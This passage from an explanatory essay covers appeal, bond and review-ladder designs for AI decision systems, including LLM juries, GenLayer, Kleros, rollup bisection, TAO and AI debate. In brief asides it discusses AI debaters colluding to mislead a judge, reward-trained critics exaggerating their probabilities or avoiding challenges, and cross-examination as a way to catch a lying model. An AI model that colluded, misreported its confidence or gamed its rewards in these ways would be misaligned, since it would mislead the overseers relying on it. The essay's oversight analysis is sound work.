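Judy can use the same method on parts of an argument. If Alice summarises a study and Bob thinks her summary is misleading, he can offer his own, and they bet on which summary Judy would find more helpful. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob disagree about how many trees there are in North America. They split the question by country and then by region until they are disagreeing about the trees on one hill, which is easy to settle. Someone who lies about the total must eventually bet on a false statement that Judy can check.

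For long arguments, Christiano replaces money with attention points, each worth about a minute of Judy's time. She gives out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the whole question, and anyone who runs out can't make further claims. To limit the effect of luck, he suggests staking no more than 1/√N of all the points on each of N similar claims. With 60 points and 100 claims, that is at most six points per claim, so the bets could cover 600 minutes of possible checking, although Judy has promised only 60.

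Alice and Bob also have a reason to settle their disagreement themselves, because Judy keeps the profit from it. They might do more research or consult another expert, then place better-informed bets.

A commenter, cousin_it, objected that the final odds would depend heavily on who was richer or more willing to take risks. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one side can risk as much as Judy's time is worth. If the people who hold a view can't risk that much between them, Judy must risk her own attention by giving them points to bet with. So a poorer party doesn't have to match everything a rich opponent could bet. But the scheme still excludes a homeowner who can't risk the cost of an adjuster's time, unless the insurer provides the points.

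Another commenter would have hesitated to offer odds of 80 to 1 even when 99% sure, because an opponent's willingness to accept suggests that the person offering the bet is wrong. The odds people offer may therefore understate how confident they were before the betting began. The commenter cousin_it also worried that Alice and Bob could cooperate to mislead Judy. Christiano acknowledged that the scheme needs at least one expert who argues for the truth, which two copies of the same AI model may not provide.

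### Bets as a substitute for moderators

The moderators of an online forum are in Judy's position, with far more posts than they can read. Christiano suggested training a model to predict what they would decide. A 2016 proposal added betting. The model would set the starting odds, people who thought it was wrong could bet against it, and the moderators would review the posts with the most disagreement. Anyone submitting a post would also have to bet that the moderators would approve it, which amounts to paying a refundable deposit. Critics pointed out that compulsory deposits would drive away contributors, and that anyone able to influence the moderators could profit from doing so.

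Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, developed a version without a prediction model. In *Prediction markets for content curation DAOs* (Buterin, 2018), users bet for or against each post at even odds, and apps hide posts with more money bet against them than for them. A moderator called Doug later reviews a few posts, possibly less than 0.01% of them, and bets on those posts pay out according to his verdicts. Users who bet on the other posts get their money back. Buterin recommends the scheme only for obvious spam and scams, because on subjective questions a forum should learn its users' own opinions rather than their guesses about Doug's.

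The chance of review matters as much as the size of the bet. Someone who is 99% sure and bets $10 makes an average profit of $9.80 if Doug reviews the post. If he reviews one post in 10,000, that falls to about a tenth of a cent, which hardly pays for reading the post. As a partial remedy, Buterin suggests choosing posts for review with a probability proportional to the money bet on them.

Challenging the most obvious errors could also pay the least. Nobody wants to bet in favour of plain spam, so those who bet against it win nothing. A developer who tried a similar system on a Reddit forum raised this problem and suggested a fund to compensate people who flag spam. Buterin replies that spammers will sometimes bet on their own posts, which provides money for their opponents. But the verifier's dilemma means that some spam must still get through.

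Doug could also bet on his own verdicts. Buterin would replace him with a large group whose votes are public, to make secret coordination harder. An AI reviewer creates a similar risk, because anyone with a copy of the model can find out its likely verdict before betting.

### A limited number of challenges

Major League Baseball limits challenges without charging money for them. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball otherwise. Since the 2026 season, the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge the call, and a camera-based tracking system decides. Each team starts with two challenges and can't challenge again after being wrong twice, except for one challenge in each extra inning, according to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*. A team keeps a challenge that succeeds, according to Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated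 Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*.

The break-even formula still applies. Preparing a challenge takes almost no effort, and the bond is the value v of having that challenge available later. If reversing the call is worth g, a team should challenge when its chance of being right exceeds v / (g + v). Teams should therefore accept worse odds late in a game, when v falls because few pitches remain on which to use the challenge, and on calls that matter more, where g is higher.

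The results fit this prediction. FanSided's *The 5 MLB teams and catchers who have ABS figured out already* (2026) reported that 60% of challenges succeeded in the first inning but only 40% in the ninth. With the bases loaded, when a call can matter most, 32% succeeded. *MLB releases Spring Training ABS challenge results* reported that in a 2025 trial, players challenged more often and succeeded less often when the count made the pitch important. These figures are averages, not thresholds, and late or important pitches may also be harder to judge.

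Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026) reported 10,557 challenges over the regular season, or 4.35 per game, and 5,686 of them succeeded. Catchers were right 59% of the time, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers probably do better because they have a good view and less reason for wishful thinking than a batter facing a strikeout. Early in the season, players challenged only 2.6% of ball and strike calls, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

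A high success rate can mean that a challenger is too cautious. Among catchers with at least 75 challenges, J.T. Realmuto had the highest rate, at 81%. But William Contreras prevented the most runs by the league's estimate, though he won only 57% of his 185 challenges. An AI critic that wins almost every challenge may likewise be leaving many probable errors unchallenged.

Challengers may also improve with practice. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) found that the number of challenges and batters' success rate rose in the playoffs. If challengers had only become willing to challenge when less sure, they would have made more challenges but won a smaller share of them. Better judgment could explain both increases, but so could worse umpiring or the stronger teams that reach the playoffs.

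Challenge budgets suit participants who expect to return. A consumer group or an AI critic that reviews thousands of files has a reason to save a challenge, but a homeowner with one claim does not, so the homeowner's v is zero. The operator must also stop people from opening new accounts to get more challenges, which is a form of Sybil attack. Replacing lost challenges gradually, instead of all at once each month, would avoid a rush of weak challenges before unused ones expire.

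### Paying with effort

Requiring effort can also deter weak appeals, as *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) found in a field experiment on Reddit. Volunteer moderators there can ban people from a forum but must let them appeal. An appeal takes seconds to send and much longer to investigate. Atreja and colleagues worked with moderators to build a bot that asks banned users to complete a form before a moderator sees the appeal. The form asks which rule they broke, why they broke it and what they would do differently. It also shows them five comments and asks which ones the forum should allow. Users who completed the form took a median of 4 minutes and 50 seconds.

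The experiment ran from April to August 2022 on r/pics, a forum with over 29 million members. It included 880 users who appealed, and the bot randomly assigned each of them to either the usual process or the form.

| Outcome | Usual process | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals that moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
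| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form cut the number of appeals that reached moderators by 70%, but the number they granted fell only slightly, so the share they granted rose from 11% to 32%. To test whether weaker appeals were dropping out, Atreja and colleagues trained a classifier on 6,543 earlier appeals to predict success from the first message alone. Users with a higher predicted chance of success were more likely to complete the form.

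Granted appeals fell only slightly, but the form may still have deterred some users with good cases. The success rate per submitted appeal was 11.0% without the form and 9.5% with it. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, so the form could have prevented up to half of the successful appeals. The extra information may also have helped some users win while the work of providing it discouraged others, and the totals wouldn't show this. Atreja and colleagues point out that the form may have been harder for people whose first language isn't English, and that the results come from a single forum.

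The experiment also ended before ChatGPT came out. A language model can now write a thoughtful apology in seconds, so a form that once took five minutes may now take almost no effort. Requiring effort can still help screen challenges if the task calls for something a model can't invent, such as a dated receipt or the name of a plumber whom the adjuster can phone. Even then, the operator should ask only for evidence that the reviewer will use, so that people with good cases do little unnecessary work.

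### What an AI challenger can lose

As with an AI decision maker, a bond affects the company that runs an AI challenger, not the model. An outside company should have to pay the bond in advance, because one set up only to file challenges could close before paying its debts.

If the insurer runs both the ladder and the critic, a cash bond only moves money between its own accounts. The equivalent is a penalty in training. Suppose a successful challenge earns one point and a failed one costs b points. A critic trained to maximise its score should challenge when its chance of winning exceeds

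b / (1 + b).

A penalty of two-thirds of a point gives a threshold of 40%, and a penalty of nine points gives 90%. This works only if the model can estimate its chances, which is also true of the escalation rules that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested.

Attention points or a challenge budget can also work, but the model must have learned to value what these let it do. If training rewards a critic for each error it exposes, a lost challenge reduces the rewards it can earn later. All copies of the critic must share one budget, or the operator could erase the penalty by starting another copy.

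The insurer could instead ask the critic for its probability of winning and send the file to a reviewer whenever that probability exceeds the threshold. A critic rewarded only for successful challenges would learn to exaggerate. To discourage this, the insurer can penalise the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The average penalty is lowest when the critic states its true estimate. The insurer must also review some randomly chosen files below the threshold to learn whether the low estimates were accurate.

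A critic could also avoid every penalty for failed challenges by never challenging anything. The insurer can prevent this by penalising the critic for each planted error it misses.

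## Choosing the number and kind of review levels

The operator must provide a reviewer for challenged decisions and decide how many further appeals the loser can make. Each extra level is another chance to correct an error, but it costs money and is another point at which people with good cases may give up.

### How errors add up across levels

In the basic version of Shavell's 2006 model, the first decision can differ from the correct amount by at most the cost of an appeal. With several levels, the highest reviewer sets the amount it thinks correct, because nobody can overrule it. The reviewer one level down can depart from that amount by up to the cost of the last appeal without prompting one. The same reasoning applies at each lower level, so the first decision can differ from the top reviewer's choice by up to the total cost of all the appeals.

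Suppose the correct payment on a claim is $2,400, which is what the insurer's final panel would award. An appeal to the stronger AI model costs each side $20, an appeal to the human adjuster $200, and an appeal to the panel $500. The AI system, the model and the adjuster would each pay $1,500 if their decisions could not be appealed. With appeals, the adjuster would pay $1,900, since a homeowner gains nothing by spending $500 to get $500 more. The model would then pay $200 less than the adjuster, or $1,700, and the AI system pays $20 less than the model, or $1,680. The homeowner doesn't appeal and loses $720, the sum of the three costs.

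The error is this large only if every reviewer below the panel leans the same way. In this table, the AI system always prefers to pay $1,500.

| Model prefers | Adjuster prefers | Adjuster would pay | Model would pay | AI system pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,900 | $1,700 | $1,680 |
| $1,500 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,200 | $2,180 |
| $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,380 |
| $1,500 | $3,000 | $2,900 | $2,700 | $2,680 |

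If the panel were the only reviewer, the AI system would pay $1,900. Adding two levels therefore makes the decision worse when both new reviewers share the system's bias, and much better when both agree with the panel. In the last row, an overgenerous adjuster causes an AI system that tends to underpay to overpay instead.

An operator can limit the damage from biased reviewers by letting challengers skip levels. If the homeowner could go straight to the panel for $500 at any stage, no payment below $1,900 would stand. Raising the cost steeply from level to level also limits the damage. When each appeal costs twice as much as the one below, the total cost of all appeals is always less than twice the cost of the last one, so the lower levels add little to the possible error.

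Nobody appeals in this model, so extra levels cost nothing to run. But an AI system that makes honest mistakes will keep prompting appeals, so each level is worth having only if its benefits justify its running costs.

### When an extra level pays for itself

Suppose 100 homeowners challenge denials. Sending every file to the adjuster at $200 each costs $20,000. If a model reviews them first for $5 each and 20 homeowners go on to the adjuster, the total is $4,500, a saving of $15,500.

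Some of the people who stop after the model's ruling would have won if they had appealed to the adjuster. If each wrongly denied claim counts as a loss of $2,400, seven such people are enough to cancel the saving. The insurer can estimate how many there are by having the adjuster review a random sample of the abandoned files. If the number is too high, the insurer could improve the model, make the second appeal easier, or remove the model's level of review.

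### Screening before a full review

A reviewer can also take a quick look at a case to decide whether it deserves a full review. Many supreme courts choose their cases this way. Shavell's 2010 article works out when this screening is worthwhile. It keeps the earlier figures of $100,000 for a full appeal and $250,000 for a reversal, and adds a screening that costs $20,000. The screening shows whether a full appeal has a 90% or a 10% chance of success.

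After good news, a full appeal is worth 90% of $250,000 minus its $100,000 cost, or $125,000. After bad news, it is worth less than it costs, so the case ends. If q is the chance of success before screening, the probability of good news must be (q − 0.1) / 0.8 for the two results to average out to q. Screening is therefore worth

(q − 0.1) / 0.8 × $125,000 − $20,000,

while going straight to a full appeal is worth q × $250,000 − $100,000.

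| Chance of success | Value of screening first | Value of direct appeal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$12,188 | −$62,500 | Drop the case |
| 30% | $11,250 | −$25,000 | Screen |
| 50% | $42,500 | $25,000 | Screen |
| 80% | $89,375 | $100,000 | Direct appeal |

It is best to drop cases below about 23%, screen those between 23% and 69%, and send the rest straight to full review. Screening therefore lets some cases below the earlier threshold of 40% reach full review, and it avoids full reviews of many cases above that threshold that turn out to be weak.

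Shavell argues that appellants should choose whether to have their case screened first or go straight to a full hearing. The best choice depends on the chance of success, which the appellant has already estimated but the court could learn only by screening the case. Appellants also have some reason to choose well, because screening could save them the expense of a hopeless appeal, while those with strong cases would rather not pay for an unnecessary step. Shavell found no legal system that offers both routes. He suggests adding screening as an option at the first level of appeal, but he would not give people a right to a full hearing at the US Supreme Court, partly because much of the value of its rulings goes to people other than the appellant.

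If appellants pay only 40% of the cost of each route, they will ask for screening once their chance of success exceeds 13%, and for a full appeal once it exceeds 47%. A fee for the remaining cost, as described earlier, raises these thresholds back to 23% and 69%.

Shavell assumes that a court's screening predicts the outcome of an appeal better than the appellant can, because the court is predicting its own ruling. An AI model that screens cases for a human adjuster is predicting someone else's ruling, so what it tells appellants about their chances will probably be less reliable. Reviewers may also refuse too many cases to save work, and Shavell warns in an earlier article that the power to refuse appeals weakens the effect of appeals on the first decision maker. An operator should therefore send a random sample of refused cases for full review.

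Screening is useful only if its result can change what happens next. In Shavell's example, with a $2,400 claim and a $200 review, an unfavorable screening result would change nothing, because a 10% chance of correcting the decision is still worth $240, more than the review costs. Screening is more useful for small claims. If a correction is worth only $300, a $200 review is worthwhile only when the chance of success is at least 67%. Adding a $5 screening with the same accuracy makes it worthwhile to consider any case with a chance of success above about 16%, and only cases above 88% go straight to full review.

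### Larger panels

When a dispute reaches the next level, the operator can improve on the previous ruling by using more reviewers, a stronger reviewer or a different kind of reviewer. Adding reviewers is easiest when they are AI models, since the operator can run as many as it can pay for. The usual argument for adding them is Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

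The middle column below shows this for reviewers who are each right 80% of the time. In the last column, they are also right 80% of the time on average, but a tenth of cases mislead all of them.

| Panel size | Errors are independent | A tenth of cases mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | Just under 90% |
| 23 | 99.9% | Just under 90% |

No panel can exceed 90% in the last column, and five reviewers achieve almost all of the possible improvement. Higher levels may also receive more than their share of misleading cases, because people whose evidence the models misread are among those who keep appealing. If each model is right only 40% of the time on some type of case, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%. Enlarging the panel then makes a wrong ruling more likely and makes it look better supported.

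Smaller panels can sometimes do as well as larger ones. Levmore argues in *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions* that a single judge should hear most appeals. If that judge would uphold the decision, the case ends. Otherwise, a second appellate judge joins and decides the case. Either way, two judges support the final ruling, counting the one in the lower court.

If judges are independent and right 80% of the time, Levmore's procedure is about 90% accurate, the same as a panel of three new judges, but needs only 1.32 judges per appeal on average. This accuracy depends on the first decision being reliable enough to count as a vote. If only half of the challenged decisions are right, the procedure is 80% accurate, no better than a single new judge, while a panel of three would still reach about 90%. The procedure would then reverse only 4% of correct decisions but leave 36% of wrong ones standing.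 An AI ladder should therefore use it only where challenged decisions are usually right or a wrong reversal does much more harm than an uncorrected error.

### Juries of different models

How much a panel of AI models helps depends on how much the models' errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model attempted every problem once without seeing the others' work. Liu then used their most common answer to choose among 12 answers that Qwen had generated, and compared this method with two ways of using a single model. The best possible score in this table is below 100% because sometimes none of the 12 answers was right.

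| Test | Most common of the 12 answers | One model scores its own answers | Jury of four models | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

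The jury did best on all four tests, but the 20-point gain on AIME amounts to six problems, and the gain on GPQA could be chance. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested, so the differences between methods matter more here than the scores. Having a model score its own answers usually worked less well than taking a simple majority vote among those answers. This suggests that reviewers in a ladder should decide a file for themselves before reading the ruling under appeal.

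Liu suggests trusting the jury's unanimous answers and escalating the problems on which it splits. This rule misses errors that all the models share. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME 2024 problem, but they did on 3% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro figure to the test's multiple-choice format, in which wrong answers often coincide because there are only ten options.

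A ruling that either upholds or reverses a decision has only two options, so wrong votes always coincide. Liu's formula shows how much this matters. The chance that M models all give the same wrong answer is

s^M × (the chance that all M are wrong),

where s is the chance that a model, when it is wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. Four models that are each right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, are all wrong in about 1.8% of cases, compared with 0.16% if they were independent. If half of their wrong answers are the common one, they agree on it in only about 0.1% of cases. When s is 1, as in an uphold-or-reverse ruling, the figure stays at 1.8%. The operator can make shared errors easier to notice by asking each model for the amount it would pay and the fact it relied on most. Two models might both uphold a denial, one because of old stains and the other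 because of a missing receipt, and that disagreement would be a reason to escalate.

### GenLayer's growing panels

The blockchain project GenLayer uses juries of language models to settle questions that ordinary blockchain programs can't, such as whether a piece of work meets the terms of a contract. Its validators are operators who each run a model of their choice. One validator, the leader, proposes a result. The others work on the question independently and submit encrypted votes so that they can't copy each other. The network accepts the result if a majority agrees. GenLayer cites Condorcet's theorem as the reason to trust that majority.

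According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, anyone can appeal a result within a set period by posting a bond. A new group of validators first decides whether the result needs to be reconsidered. If so, a new leader proposes a fresh result, and the old and new validators vote on it together. The number of validators roughly doubles with each further appeal. Because the original validators vote again, their mistakes can carry over into the next round.

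GenLayer has also published a simulator of its fee rules, whose settings may differ from those on a live network. In the simulator, a case begins with 5 validators, and the first appeal brings in 7 new ones. If they overturn the result, 11 validators take the next vote. Later votes involve 23, 47 and 95 validators, and eventually 1,000. A successful appellant gets back 1.5 times the bond, and an unsuccessful one loses it all. Somebody with no other stake in the case therefore risks the whole bond to win half of it, and needs a 67% chance of success to break even, however large the bond is. These terms discourage outsiders from appealing uncertain cases, where a second look could be most useful.

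Validators who vote with the minority in an ordinary round lose part of their fees, according to GenLayer's description of the simulator. This discourages careless voting, but it also rewards validators for predicting how the others will vote. The safest way to match the majority is to run the same model as everyone else, which would remove the variety that makes the panel useful. An operator building its own jury can avoid this by choosing the models itself and paying each the same fee regardless of its vote.

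GenLayer was still in testing in mid-2026. GenLayer's *Networks*, last updated in June, lists two test networks and two development environments but no main network. On the first test network, partner companies supplied validators with models free of charge, so the validators' choice of model hardly mattered. GenLayer says the second, Bradbury, is for learning which models work best. Both test networks give away their currency, so they can't show whether people would risk real money on an appeal. In July, the GenLayer Foundation and 26 companies launched Internet Court, an open standard for settling disputes between AI agents, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026).

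### Stronger reviewers and different kinds of reviewer

A stronger model can correct errors in difficult reasoning, such as misreading how two clauses of a policy interact. But it may repeat the weaker model's mistakes, as GPT-6 did with JEV's most confident errors. A different kind of reviewer, such as the adjuster who phones the plumber, can use methods or evidence that the models below did not have.

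The operator can compare the three options on its own cases. It could mix 100 rulings it knows to be wrong with correct ones and give the same files to a larger panel, a stronger model and a human adjuster. The best value is the option with the lowest cost per net correction, which is the number of errors it corrects minus the number of correct rulings it spoils. The best option may differ by level. A larger panel could remove random slips at level one, but if the remaining errors come from missing evidence, the level-two reviewer should be someone who can obtain it.

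### Kleros and its human juries

Kleros is a blockchain arbitration service that uses people at every level. *What Can Mediators Learn From Kleros* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2022) describes how it works. Jurors deposit tokens to join a pool for a particular subject, and Kleros picks jurors from the pool at random for each case. They read the parties' evidence and vote. Jurors who vote with the majority receive the fee the parties paid and a share of the minority's deposits.

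In the system described in Nethermind's *Kleros 2.0*, anyone can appeal. Each appeal goes to a much larger jury, so fees rise exponentially and most disputes end early. The final outcome determines which jurors count as right in every earlier round. If only one juror in a round voted for that outcome, that juror collects all of the round's fees and lost deposits. Nethermind calls this the "lone voice of reason" effect. It gives first-round jurors a reason to consider what a larger jury would decide, much as the threat of an appeal influences the first decision maker in Shavell's model.

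Kleros also matches the level of review to the type of case. Each court sets its own fee per juror, and Kleros suggests that a court for routine content moderation should charge less than one whose jurors must look for software bugs. An AI ladder could likewise use an inexpensive first reviewer for small claims and a specialist for unusual ones.

### Bonds that grow with each round

A ladder with a fixed bond and no limit on appeals would let a determined party keep appealing until the other side gave up. Some blockchain systems prevent this by making each challenge cost more than the last. On Reality.eth, where people post answers to factual questions for other programs to use, anyone can replace the current answer by posting at least twice the previous bond. An answer becomes final if nobody replaces it in time. Ten doublings raise a $50 bond above $50,000, so few disputes can last long.

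Augur, a prediction market, applies a similar rule to disputes about the outcomes of events its users bet on. Challengers must stake enough on their preferred answer to make its total twice the total behind all other answers. If an answer has $100 behind it, the first challenge costs $200. To counter it, supporters of the original answer must add $300 to bring their total to $400, and the next challenge costs $600. Before any deductions, backers of the winning answer can gain half of what they staked, because the losing stakes total half as much as the winning ones.

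Growing bonds favour whoever has more money. Suppose an insurer backs a wrong denial with a $50 bond, and each new bond must be double the last. The homeowner posts $100, the insurer $200, the homeowner $400 and the insurer $800. The homeowner would now have to post $1,600, but started with $1,500 and has only $1,000 left. The denial stands, and the insurer also collects the homeowner's $500.

The usual defence is that a richer outsider could step in. Someone who posted the $1,600 could win up to $1,050 from the insurer, so stepping in would be worthwhile for anyone at least 60% sure the denial was wrong. This can work in a prediction market, where the disputed facts are usually public, but outsiders here can't see the homeowner's photographs or the plumber's report.

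Larger juries make the problem worse because each added juror must be paid. Aragon's *Appeals*, which documents another blockchain court, sets the deposit for an appeal at three times the new jurors' fees and the deposit for defending the ruling at twice those fees. Successive appeals use 9, 27 and 81 jurors. If each juror's fee is $10, the person appealing must deposit $270, $810 and then $2,430.

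Kleros says it usually asks both sides to pay for the next round and repays the winner. *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros* points out that this can work even if the fees exceed the value of the claim, and that the risk of losing more than the disputed sum encourages settlement. But if each side must deposit $500 over a $300 claim, an appellant needs a 63% chance of winning to break even, and must raise the $500 first. A large company can treat such deposits as a routine expense, so the pressure to settle falls mostly on an individual opponent.

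Growing bonds are better suited to disputes between companies, or between professional challengers who can borrow against a strong case. For individuals, the operator should pay for the higher levels and set a fixed limit on appeals, so that it doesn't need growing bonds to end disputes.

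## Narrowing a dispute to something a reviewer can judge

Higher levels of review take a lot of work, partly because each new reviewer looks at the whole case again. If the two sides first narrow their disagreement to one small point, the last reviewer has to settle only that point. Computer scientists developed this approach for calculations, where it works almost perfectly. They have since extended it to neural networks and to questions of judgement, where it depends on more assumptions.

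### Bisection

The method comes from refereed delegation of computation. A client with a weak computer sends the same calculation to two servers and assumes that at least one is honest. If their answers match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee works out which server is wrong, even though the referee could never do the whole calculation.

Suppose the calculation has a million steps. The servers agree on the starting state but report different final states, where a state is everything a computer needs to continue the calculation. The referee asks both for the state after step 500,000. If their answers match, the referee looks at the second half, and otherwise at the first half. Either way, the disputed stretch is half as long, and it still starts at an agreed state and ends at a disputed one. If the servers first differ at step 700,000, the stretch shrinks to steps 500,000–1,000,000,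 then 500,000–750,000, then 625,000–750,000. Twenty halvings leave a single step, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The referee carries out that step and sees which server reported it correctly.

A cheating server gains nothing by lying about the intermediate states. The honest server always reports the correct state, so any state on which the two agree must be correct. The last remaining step therefore starts from a correct state, and the cheating server has claimed a wrong result for that step.

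States can be very large, so the servers exchange hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes if any part of the data changes. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026) gives an example with four steps, whose results are z1, z2, z3 and z4. The server hashes z1 and z2 together and z3 and z4 together, then combines the two hashes into one, called the root. It publishes the root with its answer, which prevents it from changing its claimed results later. A challenger who gets a different root reveals the two hashes beneath it, and the server does the same. The two sides' hashes of z1 and z2 match, but their hashes of z3 and z4 don't, so both sides reveal z3 and z4. They differ on z3, so the referee applies the third step to the agreed z2.

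An optimistic rollup uses the blockchain to settle disputes. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (Tas, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of this process in which the party defending a result divides the disputed transactions into pieces and posts the state at the end of each. The challenger picks a piece it considers wrong, and the two parties repeat the process on that piece until only one instruction remains, which the blockchain can run. Dividing a million steps into ten pieces each time takes six rounds, compared with twenty when halving, but each round requires more data. The operator could also post a state after every few transactions from the start. A challenger could then prove an error in a single message, but the operator would have to post the extra states for every batch, disputed or not.

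### What one honest challenger needs

One honest challenger is enough against any number of dishonest ones, because the referee checks a fact instead of counting votes. Capretto, Ceresa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* that an honest participant who plays properly always wins, but that the winner of a game isn't always right, because the other side may have lost on purpose or stopped responding. A rollup therefore waits until all challenges have ended and accepts a result only if somebody still has money staked on it.

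The guarantee holds only if the calculation is deterministic, so that everyone who runs it correctly gets exactly the same states. The challenger also needs the data, because if an operator withholds the transactions, nobody else can repeat the calculation or dispute a false result. An insurer's confidential files create the same problem for outsiders. Some rollups save money by posting only a hash of each batch and relying on a committee to supply the transactions on request. To deal with a dishonest committee, Capretto and colleagues designed extra dispute games in which anyone can show that a batch is invalid or unavailable. They proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that an honest player can win these games. They knew of no such proof for the games that rollups already used.

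Tas and colleagues also assume that messages arrive within a known delay, the blockchain keeps working, and an honest watcher is always present. If many challengers dispute the same result, the rollup needs rules that stop an attacker from prolonging the process with fake accounts.

### Neural networks and rounding

Neural networks usually fail the determinism condition. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. A computer that keeps three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,010. The graphics processors that run neural networks add numbers in an order that varies with the hardware and sometimes between runs. Two honest parties could therefore publish different hashes, and a reviewer using ordinary bisection would conclude that one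 of them had cheated.

EigenAI avoids this by fixing the hardware and software so that every run is identical. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead allows small differences. It treats a model as a sequence of operators, such as matrix multiplications, and sets two tolerances for each one. The first is a theoretical limit on how much rounding error the operator could produce. For the second, the researchers ran each model on 50 inputs across four types of graphics processor, recorded how much the results differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For the language models tested, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

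A TAO dispute has four stages:

1. The company running the model publishes its result with hashes of the input, the output and the model. The result becomes final if nobody challenges it in time.
2. A challenger repeats the run. If the difference exceeds the measured tolerance, the challenger opens a dispute.
3. The company divides the model into consecutive pieces. The challenger picks the first piece whose output is outside the tolerance, and they divide that piece again until one operator is left.
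4. If the operator's output breaks the theoretical limit, the company loses. If it breaks only the measured tolerance, a committee repeats the operation and votes.

The vote weakens the guarantee, because exposing a small error requires an honest majority on the committee, while one honest challenger can still expose a large one. Yao and colleagues tested how much this matters by attacking their own system. They altered the numbers inside each model to change its prediction while staying within the tolerances. With the measured tolerances, none of the 1,250 attacks on each model succeeded, even when they tripled the tolerances. With only theoretical limits based on probable rounding errors, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded. With only worst-case theoretical limits, up to 58.6% of attacks on BERT-large, an older language model, succeeded. The system raised no disputes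 in 1,000 honest runs of each model.

TAO's overhead was modest. Its required settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. Disputes took 11 to 13 rounds when each round halved the model. In tests on BERT-large, they took about three rounds when each round divided the model into 12 or more pieces. During a dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times as much computation as a single run requires. Each dispute also used about 2 million units of gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. However, the researchers used a test network and ignored communication delays. They also tested Qwen3-8B on predicting only one token, or piece of text, while a full answer requires a separate prediction for every token.

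TAO also needs people to look for errors, so it combines voluntary challenges with random audits that users pay for. If the system never penalises an honest run, a company that saves $0.80 by running a smaller model and has a 5% chance of being caught must stand to lose more than $16 for the substitution to be unprofitable.

The design suits open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. The developer of a closed model would have to give selected challengers access.

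Like EigenAI's reruns, these checks show only whether the company ran the promised model correctly, not whether the model's decision was right. A homeowner could use them to prove that an insurer ran a cheaper model than the one it promised.

### Narrowing an argument

AI debate applies the same idea to claims that no calculation can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from code review. One AI system submits a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company uses a different version. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the change.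 This is recursive debate, in which each round takes up one part of the previous argument, much like Christiano's bets on parts of an argument.

The researchers who proposed debate in 2018 also proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only short checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) expresses the condition for an answer being right as a chain of arguments and replies. There must be an argument c1 such that, for every reply c2, there is an argument c3, and so on, until the judge accepts the whole exchange. The side with the right answer therefore has a good response to anything its opponent can say.

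The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes the final check correctly. Experiments would have to measure how accurate real judges are. The theorem shows only that a winning strategy exists, and a model would still have to learn it. The same paper argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning.

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano later strengthened debate with cross-examination, which lets one debater question several copies of the other that cannot communicate. With a language model, this means asking it again after removing the earlier messages. A copy that doesn't know about another copy's lie will struggle to support it. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), cross-examination extends the theorem to NEXP, a larger class of problems that includes some whose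 solutions are far too long for a judge to read.

Cross-examination can also replace the twenty rounds of bisection with one. One debater, Alice, writes out an entire calculation. Her opponent, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much the judge must read. For a circuit of s simple logic gates, the number of bits is at most

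log₂(s) + 3.

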